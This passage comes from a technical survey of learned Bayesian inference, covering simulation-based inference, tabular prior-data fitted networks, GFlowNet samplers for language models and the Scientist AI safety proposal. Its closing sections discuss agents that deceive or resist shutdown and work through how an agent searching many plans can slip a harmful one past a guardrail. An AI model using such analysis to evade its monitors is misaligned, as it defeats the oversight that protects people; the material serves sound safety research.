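Stevenson and colleagues measured this on 100 simulated datasets of 500 participants each, where they knew the true population means and variances. They compared their sampler with two alternatives. In the first, a network handles five participants at a time and a further step combines its answers. In the second, a single network reads the whole dataset. Each method was trained on about 26 million simulated participants. The table shows averages over six parameters. Coverage is for 95% intervals, and errors are in units of the prior's standard deviation, so a method that ignored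 the data would have an error of about 1.

| Method | Coverage, means | Coverage, variances | Error, means | Error, variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating sampler | 93% | 89% | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Five participants at a time | 75% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Whole dataset at once | 97% | 96% | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Combining the estimates from small groups gave intervals for the variances that missed the true values half the time. The network that took all the data as input had the best coverage but the largest errors, because its estimates stayed close to the prior. Even the alternating sampler's intervals covered one of the variances only 77% of the time.

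A bias too small to matter for one observation can dominate the error in a population estimate. Suppose each event's posterior has standard deviation 1 and the network places it 0.1 too high. With 100 events, the statistical uncertainty in the population average is about 0.1, the same size as the bias. With 10,000 events it is 0.01, so the estimate is off by about ten times its statistical uncertainty. Pinchbeck and colleagues expect future observatories to detect about one merger a minute, or 10,000 a week. Weighting each event's samples against the likelihood before combining them would remove this bias, if the likelihood is right.

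Errors in the inference network can also affect the choice between simulators. Scientists usually compare simulators by the evidence, p(x), which they can estimate by averaging the importance weights. If the network misses one of two equal peaks, the estimate for its simulator is halved. If this happened on ten independent observations, an equally good simulator without this error would appear about 1,000 times more probable. The calculated uncertainty would not reveal the problem, because it comes from the same weights.

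Low efficiency also makes comparisons between the two waveform models unreliable. For the event GW200129, Dax and colleagues report log evidences that differ by 4.4 nats, or odds of about 80 to 1. But the efficiencies were 0.1% and 0.4%, the recording contained a burst of noise, and both models may describe the signal poorly.

Scientists may rewrite or abandon a simulator that loses such a comparison, so inference errors can still change the model indirectly. Delaunoy suggests treating a model that fails under approximate inference as improbable rather than refuted, so that scientists can return to it if the approximation turns out to have caused the failure.

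## Prior-data fitted networks for tables

In neural posterior estimation, a network takes an observation and estimates the parameters of one simulator. A prior-data fitted network also trains on simulated pairs, but it takes a whole labelled dataset and predicts the label of a new row. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. It is used mainly on tables, such as a list of customers with columns for age, contract and past bills, and a label recording who left. The usual approach fits a model to the labelled rows. A prior-data fitted network is instead a transformer that takes the labelled rows and the new row together, and its attention layers let each row draw on the others. It makes the prediction in one pass without changing any weights, so it learns from a new dataset through inference alone.

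### The loss and what minimises it

The latent variable is the task, meaning the unknown rule that links the columns to the label. The prior is a program that invents tasks. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task from the prior and generate a dataset from it.
2. Hide the labels of some rows.
3. Give the network the remaining rows, D, and the columns of a hidden row, x. It returns a distribution q(y | x, D) over the label.
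4. Change the weights to lower −log q for the true label.

Many tasks could have produced the same D and x. Among simulations that share them, the label follows the exact Bayesian prediction p(y | x, D), which averages the predictions of every possible task, weighted by its posterior probability given D. As with any inference network trained on simulated pairs, the average loss equals the average KL divergence from the exact prediction to the network's, plus a constant, so the exact prediction minimises the loss.

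For example, suppose each dataset is four coin tosses and the prior draws the chance of heads, θ, uniformly between 0 and 1. Among the invented datasets with three heads and one tail, the next toss lands heads two-thirds of the time. Predicting 2/3 therefore gives the lowest loss, and a network can make this prediction by counting heads, without estimating θ.

As in neural posterior estimation, the argument assumes a flexible enough network and unlimited training. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) states that the result holds for every dataset the prior can produce. The loss does not constrain the network on other datasets.

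The network follows Bengio's proposal to skip explicit latent variables, so it does not output the rule itself. *SelectPFN* (2026) points out that such a network uses every column, so analysts can work out which columns matter only afterwards, without error guarantees. One way round this is to use the latent variable as the label, as the isotope paper does to estimate how much each food contributes to a diet. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to return posterior samples of a model's latent variables, and these were about as good as samples from conventional methods.

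### From thirty rows to a million

Müller and colleagues first tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A formula gives the exact predictions, and the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from them. No such formula exists when the smoothness and scale of the functions also vary at random. In that case, the network had a lower loss than the two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

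On about 20 real tables with only 30 labelled rows each, a prior-data fitted network trained on tasks generated by random neural networks ranked best on average. It beat XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The network took 13 seconds for all the tables, while XGBoost took 21 hours, most of it spent searching for good settings.

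TabPFN applied the idea to larger tables. Its first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Its developer, Prior Labs, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the version released in September 2026 handles a million rows and 6,000 columns. TabICL is an open alternative. Both train on tables generated by structural causal models, which are random graphs where each node computes a random function of the nodes that feed into it, plus noise. Some nodes become columns and one becomes the label. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates that leading networks of this kind were trained on 40 to 100 billion rows or more.

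### Prior, context and amortisation error

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, compare a network's loss on real tasks with that of an oracle that predicts with each task's true rule. If the prior can express a share λ of the real tasks, the excess loss is

coverage + λ × (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

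Context error is the loss that remains even with exact Bayesian prediction because the number of labelled rows is limited. In the coin example, it is 0.19 nats before any toss and 0.07 after four.

Amortisation error, the only term that pretraining can reduce, is the KL divergence from the exact prediction to the network's, averaged over the prior. It includes every source of difference between the two predictions, so it corresponds to the whole inference gap of the earlier sections, not only to the amortisation gap.

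The remaining terms make up the prior error. Coverage is the distance from each real task to the closest one the prior can generate. Transport is positive when real tasks are concentrated where the network does badly. For example, if real coins nearly always land the same way, then after four tosses the network gives the usual side a probability of only 5/6, which loses about 0.18 nats, 0.11 more than its average loss over the prior. Off-support error covers tasks and table sizes that the prior never generates. It can be negative, because a network sometimes generalises beyond its training. Extra rows may not repair a wrong prior, since *SelectPFN* cites a 2026 result by Melnychuk and colleagues that the prior's influence need not disappear as data accumulates.

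The prior is the generative model here. Like a simulator, it stays fixed during training, but developers revise it. Müller and colleagues tuned their prior on six validation datasets, and Prior Labs adjusted the TabPFN-3.5 prior to generate more realistic wide and grouped tables. If developers judge such changes by the trained network's accuracy, a prior will look worse than it is when the network approximates inference under it badly, much as the bound made model A look worse than model B.

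### A reference from 24 Markov chains

Nobody can compute the exact prediction for the priors that current networks use, because it would mean averaging over hidden nodes and an enormous number of possible graphs. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore built a prior that keeps TabICL's realistic column generator but produces the label with a simpler model, a small neural network with random Gaussian weights, because sampling the posterior of those weights is feasible.

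They trained TabICL networks from scratch on 3.2 million tables from this kind of prior. For each test task they ran 24 Markov chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, and averaged the chains' predictions. Adding chains beyond about 12 hardly improved the result. In Müller and colleagues' earlier comparison, the sampler did worse than the network, so it could not be used to measure the network's error. This time the sampler did slightly better, which means the networks follow the exact prediction closely.

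A small share of inputs accounts for most of the remaining error. The 10% of inputs with the largest divergence accounted for 60–66% of the total with 64 labelled rows, and over 80% with 1,024 or more. At 4,096 rows, the network's divergence from the pooled reference was 5.5 times that of a single chain, or 11 times when large tables were rarer in training. Multiplying the columns by 1.5, 2 or 3, which produces inputs that are unlikely under the prior, widened the gap further.

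These errors persist because they barely affect the loss. If a setting appears once in 10,000 synthetic rows, an error of a full nat there adds only 0.0001 nats to the average, so training does little to correct it. Calibration tests would also miss the problem, as they can with simulators, because the network was almost perfectly calibrated on average from 64 rows upwards.

The reference also has errors. Its chains differ most from each other at the inputs where the network's error is largest, so the two errors are hard to separate at any single input, although the network's error is several times larger overall. In a regression test with many rows and little noise, the reference got worse and the network outperformed it.

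### What disagreement between networks reveals

Hülskamp and colleagues' other test needs no reference. They trained several networks that differed only in their random seeds and training data, and averaged their predictions. For any true distribution p,

average KL(p ‖ one network) = KL(p ‖ averaged network) + gain from averaging

The gain is never negative, and it is zero only if the networks agree. It is easy to measure on synthetic data, where the labels are known, as the drop in loss when the average replaces a single network. The other term on the right is the error that the networks share, and measuring it requires p.

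Invented numbers for a yes-or-no label show the difference. The probabilities are for "yes" and the errors are in nats.

| Exact prediction | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average error of one network | Error of the averaged network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the networks agree completely and are both wrong. A reader who sees only the two networks' outputs cannot tell the top row from the middle one, even though averaging the outputs removes all of the error in one row and little in the other. Shared errors are likely in practice because the networks have the same architecture and the same settings are rare in their training.

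As the number of distinct training tables, M, grew, the part of the loss due to limited data fell roughly in proportion to 1/M. The share of predictions on which two TabICL networks chose different labels levelled off after about 10,000 tables, falling only from 9.1% to 7.6% beyond that point. Raising the number of parameters from 1.5 million to 9 million cut this share from 7.5% to 5.9%.

Averaging helped on real data. The next table shows how much it improved the mean log-probability of the correct label, compared with a single network, on 30 classification datasets from the TabArena benchmark. Each average combines eight networks, or four at the largest size.

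| Parameters per network | Gain with 1,000 labelled rows | Gain with 10,000 labelled rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.10% | 2.65% |
| 2 million | 2.89% | 2.56% |
| 7.5 million | 2.67% | 2.82% |
| 9 million | 1.69% | 1.81% |

The networks had trained on tables of at most 1,024 rows, so the gain persisted well outside that range. The gain was smaller at the largest size partly because the ensemble was smaller. Sampling many sets of weights around a single trained network gave a much smaller gain, and none beyond the training range. Chains started from each member of the ensemble added at most 0.42% to the ensemble's gain.

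Hülskamp and colleagues then trained eight full-size TabICL networks, each for about a quarter of the official number of steps. Their averaged predictions beat the typical single network on all 51 TabArena datasets and the best one on 27 of the 38 classification datasets. On the classification datasets, the ensemble's Elo rating, which is computed from pairwise wins, was 1552, compared with 1460–1514 for the single networks and 1575 for the official TabICL. The gap between the ensemble and the official TabICL is within the margin of error. Because the eight networks can train in parallel, the ensemble needs about 37% of the official training time, but it takes three times as much computation to train and eight times as much for each prediction.

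On real tables, the gain reflects more than amortisation error, because networks also disagree on datasets outside the prior's range. The median divergence between networks was about four times higher on these datasets than on those within the range. Disagreement could therefore serve as a warning, but agreement is not evidence that a prediction is right.

### What neural processes lose

Neural processes are an older design for the same job. An encoder turns each labelled point into a list of d numbers, and the network averages these lists. The average determines a distribution over a latent variable, and a decoder makes predictions from that variable. Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, bounds how far such a network falls short of the exact Gaussian process and splits the shortfall into parts with different remedies.

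The amortisation gap arises because an average discards information. Suppose the encoder computes √2 cos(πx) for a point at position x. Its outputs at 0.10 and 0.90 average to zero, and so do its outputs at 0.45 and 0.55. The network therefore has to return the same answer for both pairs, but the exact posterior variance of the latent variable is 0.30 for the first and 0.94 for the second. If the network also averages the squares and products of the encoder's outputs, it recovers the missing information. In Young's test with 500 points, this cut the gap from 0.0014 to 0.000028 nats.

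Another loss is label contamination. In a Gaussian process with known settings, the uncertainty of a prediction depends on the positions of the labelled points, not on their labels. A neural process mixes positions and labels in one summary, so its uncertainty changes when the labels do. In a trained network, the part of this variation caused by label noise shrank as points were added, while the part caused by the function itself stayed at about the same level from 5 points to 1,000. Computing the uncertainty from the positions alone removes the problem, but this only suits a Gaussian process with known settings. If the smoothness is unknown, the labels carry information about it, and a network that ignored them would do worse.

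A wider summary reduces the third loss, the information bottleneck, but does not remove it. The error shrinks exponentially with the summary's width d for very smooth functions and more slowly for rougher ones. With a standard rough kernel, doubling d divides the error bound by eight if there is one input column, but lowers it by only about 19% if there are ten.

These bounds assume a simple decoder, and much of the analysis also assumes averaging. Prior-data fitted networks use attention over the rows, so the results do not carry over directly. Young leaves open whether attention can recover the squares and products that averaging loses.

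### Current networks against conventional methods

Prior Labs reports the following results for all 51 TabArena datasets. The conventional methods had their settings tuned and several versions combined, while the two prior-data fitted networks ran with default settings. The times are for training on 1,000 rows.

| Method | Type | Elo | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | Prior-data fitted network | 1866 | 1.8 |
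| TabICLv2 | Prior-data fitted network | 1565 | 0.7 |
| RealMLP | Neural network fitted to each table | 1474 | 2,951 |
| LightGBM | Decision trees | 1404 | 417 |
| CatBoost | Decision trees | 1394 | 1,346 |
| XGBoost | Decision trees | 1352 | 693 |

TabPFN-3.5 leads RealMLP by 392 points, which corresponds to winning about nine comparisons in ten. Prior Labs sells TabPFN-3.5, but the benchmark is public, and TabICLv2, from a different group, also beat every conventional method in the table.

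TabArena's test rows come from the same population as its training rows. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark of 142 datasets. It includes tables with up to a million rows and tests on later dates or on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior-data fitted networks were clearly best on half of the datasets and tied with the best conventional method on another fifth. They did worse than conventional methods on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on new groups. After accounting for these two factors, no other property of a dataset made a significant difference. Several of the researchers work on TabPFN or TabICL, so they had no incentive to find these weaknesses.

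Both weaknesses look more like prior error than amortisation error, since most of the invented tables are much smaller and have rows drawn independently from one task. But a benchmark score can't separate the two. Prior Labs added grouped tables to TabPFN-3.5's prior and enlarged the network at the same time. The new version ranked first overall on this benchmark, but tuned neural networks still did better on large tables and when predicting for later dates or new groups. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matched the best of them on later dates and new groups, although Prior Labs let its own networks use the column that identifies the group, which the benchmark's standard procedure removes.

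## Language models and the Scientist AI proposal

A language model, like the text decoders of variational autoencoders, predicts each token from the ones before it. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage. Continuing a passage is easy, because the model draws one token after another, but filling a gap is hard. If a story begins with X and ends with Y, the missing middle Z is a latent variable with the posterior

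p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / sum of p(XZ′Y) over every possible middle Z′

Computing the numerator takes one pass through the model, but the denominator sums over every possible middle, which is about 10⁴⁷ terms for a ten-token middle and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The same formula applies to reasoning, where X is a question, Y is its answer and Z is the chain of reasoning between them. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a copy of a language model to sample from this posterior in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*.

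### Sampling in proportion to a score

The method uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a sampler that learns to produce each object with probability proportional to a given score, called the reward. Here the reward for a middle Z is p(XZY), which the original language model computes. The copy writes the middle token by token and may stop at any point.

Suppose there are only two possible middles, "a" with reward 1 and "ab" with reward 3. The right sampler writes "a" and then stops a quarter of the time. Whenever one text extends another, the right sampler satisfies

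reward of the shorter text × chance of adding the extra tokens and then stopping = reward of the longer text × chance of stopping at the shorter one

In the example, 1 × 0.75 = 3 × 0.25. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides, summed over all such pairs within a text. A sampler that stopped after "a" half the time would have 0.5 on the left and 1.5 on the right, for a loss of about 1.2. Computing the loss doesn't require the sum over all middles, and only the correct sampler makes it zero for every text.

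The training texts can therefore come from any source that gives every text some chance of appearing. Hu and colleagues mixed texts from the current sampler, a more random version of it and a store of earlier texts. A sampler trained this way is less likely to miss a peak of the posterior than one trained on the variational bound, which uses only the sampler's own draws. Hu and colleagues still call exploration an open problem.

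### Experiments with a fixed language model

In one test, a model had to generate a random integer between 0 and 100. The original model's answers were far from uniform, with a KL divergence of 3.37, and GFlowNet training reduced this to 0.0001. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that maximises the reward, taught the model to give valid numbers but left their distribution badly skewed. All valid numbers earn the same reward, so nothing in PPO training evens out their probabilities.

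Hu and colleagues trained the sampler on 900 five-sentence stories to fill in a missing fourth sentence, and had GPT-4 rate the coherence of the completed stories from 1 to 5. The sampler's stories averaged 3.4, compared with 2.7 after supervised fine-tuning on the same stories and 2.4 with prompting alone. The original stories scored 4.3.

The largest gains came in arithmetic. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had to add and subtract several numbers using a calculator that accepted only two at a time. Training used 50 worked solutions and 1,000 questions with answers, none with more than four numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

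| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 20 worked examples | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The reward was unreliable here because the language model sometimes assigned high probability to wrong reasoning. Hu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding three worked examples before each text when scoring it. PPO still found high-reward chains of reasoning that were not valid calculator calls.

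Sampling in proportion to the reward is less exposed to such errors than maximising it. If 1,000 sound chains each have a reward of 1 and one spurious chain has a reward of 10, a maximiser always returns the spurious chain, while a proportional sampler returns it about 1% of the time. This protection is limited because rewards are probabilities and their errors multiply. If the language model overrated the spurious chain by 7 nats, its reward would be about 1,100 and it would make up over half of the samples.

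### Updating the language model from the samples

In these tests the scoring model stayed fixed while the sampler was trained, as a scientist's simulator would, but one further experiment updated it. The task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review stated facts or expressed an opinion, given only 10, 20 or 50 labelled examples. The latent variable was a short reason for the label. Training the sampler was the E-step of EM. For the M-step, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on the sampled reasons together with the correct labels. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

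| Training | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning without reasons | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| Sampler trained, language model fixed | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Sampler trained, then language model updated | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |

The update raised accuracy with 10 and 50 labels and lowered it with 20. Each figure averages three runs, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence. Poor reasons from the sampler could explain the drop, but so could overfitting to 20 examples. Distinguishing these explanations would require estimating how far the sampler was from the posterior. The experiment also stopped after one round. EM would train the sampler again on the updated model, and co-adaptation can build up over repeated rounds. Bouayad's 2026 wake-sleep training of a code model tested learning from such samples more fully, and it beat ordinary fine-tuning.

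Other work has mostly used the sampler without updating the model that supplies the reward. *Proof Flow* (2024) tuned a language model with a GFlowNet objective to write formal proofs, so that computation during training would replace some of the search for each new theorem. In 2025, Lee and colleagues applied GFlowNets to red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

### Scientist AI: a proposal

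Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed building a very capable AI system around learned inference. The paper is a research plan and contains no experiments. It argues that AI agents, which pursue goals, may learn to deceive people or resist being switched off, and that a system trained only to explain and predict would be safer. Scientist AI would have two parts:

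- A world model proposes theories that explain the data, in the form of statements about causes and effects. It weights each theory by its posterior probability. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.
- An inference machine, which is a neural network, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the answer's probability, averaged over the theories.

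In the paper's example, a theory may give the probability that the grass is wet after rain, but finding the probability that it rained, given wet grass, requires summing over other explanations, such as sprinklers or snow. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes learning to estimate such a sum from sampled cases, much as a prior-data fitted network learns its predictions, but with squared error as the loss.

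The Scientist AI proposal keeps the traditional separation of model and inference, but both are learned. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page but which takes a large network to play well. Real data would be needed only to identify the theories. The inference machine could then train on as many invented examples as computing power allows, including dangerous situations that are rare in real data.

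They also give safety reasons for the design. People could read the theories even if the inference network stayed opaque. The system could treat "someone wrote X" as an observation and "X is true" as a latent variable, so that a user could ask whether X is true instead of what a person would say. Averaging over theories would also prevent false confidence. If two theories explain the data equally well and one gives an action a 40% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, the average is 20%, whereas a system that committed to one theory might report zero.

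The theories fix one correct probability for each question, so the system cannot choose answers for their effects on the world. The exception is a question that assumes something with probability zero, because any answer to it is consistent with the theories.

### How the error should shrink

These benefits depend on an inference machine that is close to exact. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computation would bring it closer, because training objectives such as the GFlowNet loss reach their minimum only at the correct probabilities. The world model can supply unlimited training examples, whereas a network that imitates human answers is limited by its data.

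The guarantee holds in the limit and gives no rate of convergence. Bengio and colleagues expect that, with finite computation, the system may miss a good theory altogether, or find one but get its details slightly wrong. For missing theories, they propose giving the system every theory people have already put forward, which does not help with theories nobody has thought of. For errors in detail, they propose confidence intervals around each probability. These intervals are unlikely to reveal a missing theory, because several networks can give the same wrong answer, as the tabular networks did.

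The separation is also incomplete, because the world model needs the probability of the data under a theory to weight that theory, and at scale the inference machine would have to estimate it. Bengio and colleagues expect this estimate to be too low for theories that are hard to compute with. Suppose theories A and B are equally simple and explain the data equally well, but the inference machine underestimates A's log-likelihood by 5 nats. A then gets a posterior probability of 1/149 instead of 1/2.

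This is co-adaptation, with theories in place of parameters. Bengio and colleagues regard it as useful because it would lead the system to use chemistry for large molecules, where quantum calculations are infeasible, and would penalise theories that contain a hidden agent, whose plans take extra computation. But it would also penalise a true theory in which an accident arises from many interacting parts. The system could then underestimate the danger while giving a confident estimate, and, as with the earnings model, more data would not necessarily correct the error.

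### Searching for the estimator's mistakes

A main use of Scientist AI would be as a guardrail that estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. A search for actions that pass the guardrail will tend to find those whose probability of harm it underestimates.

In an invented example, an agent has 10,000 candidate plans, each with a true 5% chance of causing serious harm, and the guardrail blocks any plan whose estimated chance of harm is above 1%. The guardrail's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, so a typical estimate of the odds is wrong by a factor of two or three. A plan chosen at random passes 5% of the time. An agent that submits 100 plans has a 99% chance of getting at least one through, and the lowest estimate among all 10,000 is about 0.1%.

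Bengio and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They write that a planner working with an overconfident world model can discover "false treasures" that exist only in the model. PPO's invalid calculator calls are a small experimental case of the same thing. The proposal has several defences:

- averaging over theories, and sampling in proportion to a score instead of maximising it
- blocking an action if it is harmful under any reasonably plausible reading of the safety rules
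- using a stricter threshold when the confidence interval is wide
- spending extra computation on doubtful cases, by generating explanations that reduce the uncertainty
- rejecting questions whose premises are contradictory or extremely improbable

In the example, the stricter threshold requires a plan's estimated risk to stay below 1% even after the guardrail adds two standard deviations, so only about one plan in 7,700 passes. An agent with 10,000 plans still has a 73% chance of getting one through, and the guardrail now blocks 38% of plans whose true risk is only 0.1%. Halving the inference errors while keeping the original threshold also helps, letting through about one plan in 2,000. But an agent with more computation can search through more plans, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks.

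Improbable premises need separate treatment because a conditional probability is a ratio. If a premise has probability 10⁻⁸ and the premise and harm together have probability 5 × 10⁻⁹, the chance of harm given the premise is 50%. An error of 5 × 10⁻⁹ in the joint probability can reduce that chance to 0%.

Averaging over theories would not remove errors that the inference machine makes under every theory. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to determine whether a guardrail could guarantee safety around a powerful agent, especially one that hides its goals.

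### The 2026 safety argument and its critics

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the plan further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The inference machine becomes a Predictor, and a second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for an observation or help to answer a question. The Predictor then estimates the probability of these statements. The paper describes the Explainer as a learned amortised proposal model, similar to the model from which Hu and colleagues sampled chains of thought.

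Because the Explainer's statements also train the Predictor, what the Explainer omits could affect what the Predictor learns, as an inference network's omissions affect the generative model in wake-sleep. The design guards against one such omission by requiring the Explainer to include a statement about whether each assertion in a text is true.

The paper's central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm with more than an allowed probability even behind its guardrail:

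chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised Predictors at any level of training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Neither R nor C has been measured.

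The theorem does not cover the search problem. It excludes uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or computation, hostile queries, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. An agent that searches through thousands of plans can exploit uncoordinated mistakes by the Predictor, because the search selects the useful ones. The theorem also measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal.

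Many of the objections that the paper answers come from earlier work on AI safety:

- A system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who act on its answers, and some predictions make themselves come true. The paper's reply is that training never rewards the Predictor for such effects, and that any choice between self-fulfilling predictions falls to separate code that people can inspect.
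- A network trained only to predict might still develop goals of its own. The reply is that a harmful goal would have to produce a consistent pattern of errors, which is rare among possible Predictors and raises the training loss.
- A model's answers may not match what it has represented internally, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues consider it only partly solved, since the Explainer can express only what fits into words.
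- Most training text records what people said, so the Predictor might not learn to judge what is true in fields with few verified facts. The paper assumes that it will, and says this assumption needs testing.

*AI Safety* (2026) makes a milder criticism. It treats the Predictor as one useful component that would still need independent verification and operational controls.

### What LawZero has built and tested

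Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors. The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that the governments of Canada and Germany had since provided CAN$300 million. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from NVIDIA and said the donation would be essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale.

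The published work on Scientist AI is still mainly design and theory. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) wrote a non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, in March, and the theorem followed in July. The July paper sets out what converting raw text into facts and reported claims must achieve, but does not give a finished algorithm for doing it.

LawZero also lists an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers blanked out some of a model's internal activations, or added noise to them, while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. The study is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is in training, but it does not test the Predictor or the guardrail.

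LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the guardrail with a hypothetical example. A user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The article also says that the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

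The July paper suggests that one way to start is to fine-tune an existing language model with the new objective and compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. Testing the search problem would also require running an optimiser that looks for harmful actions the guardrail rates as safe, and counting how many it finds as both the optimiser and the guardrail get more computation.
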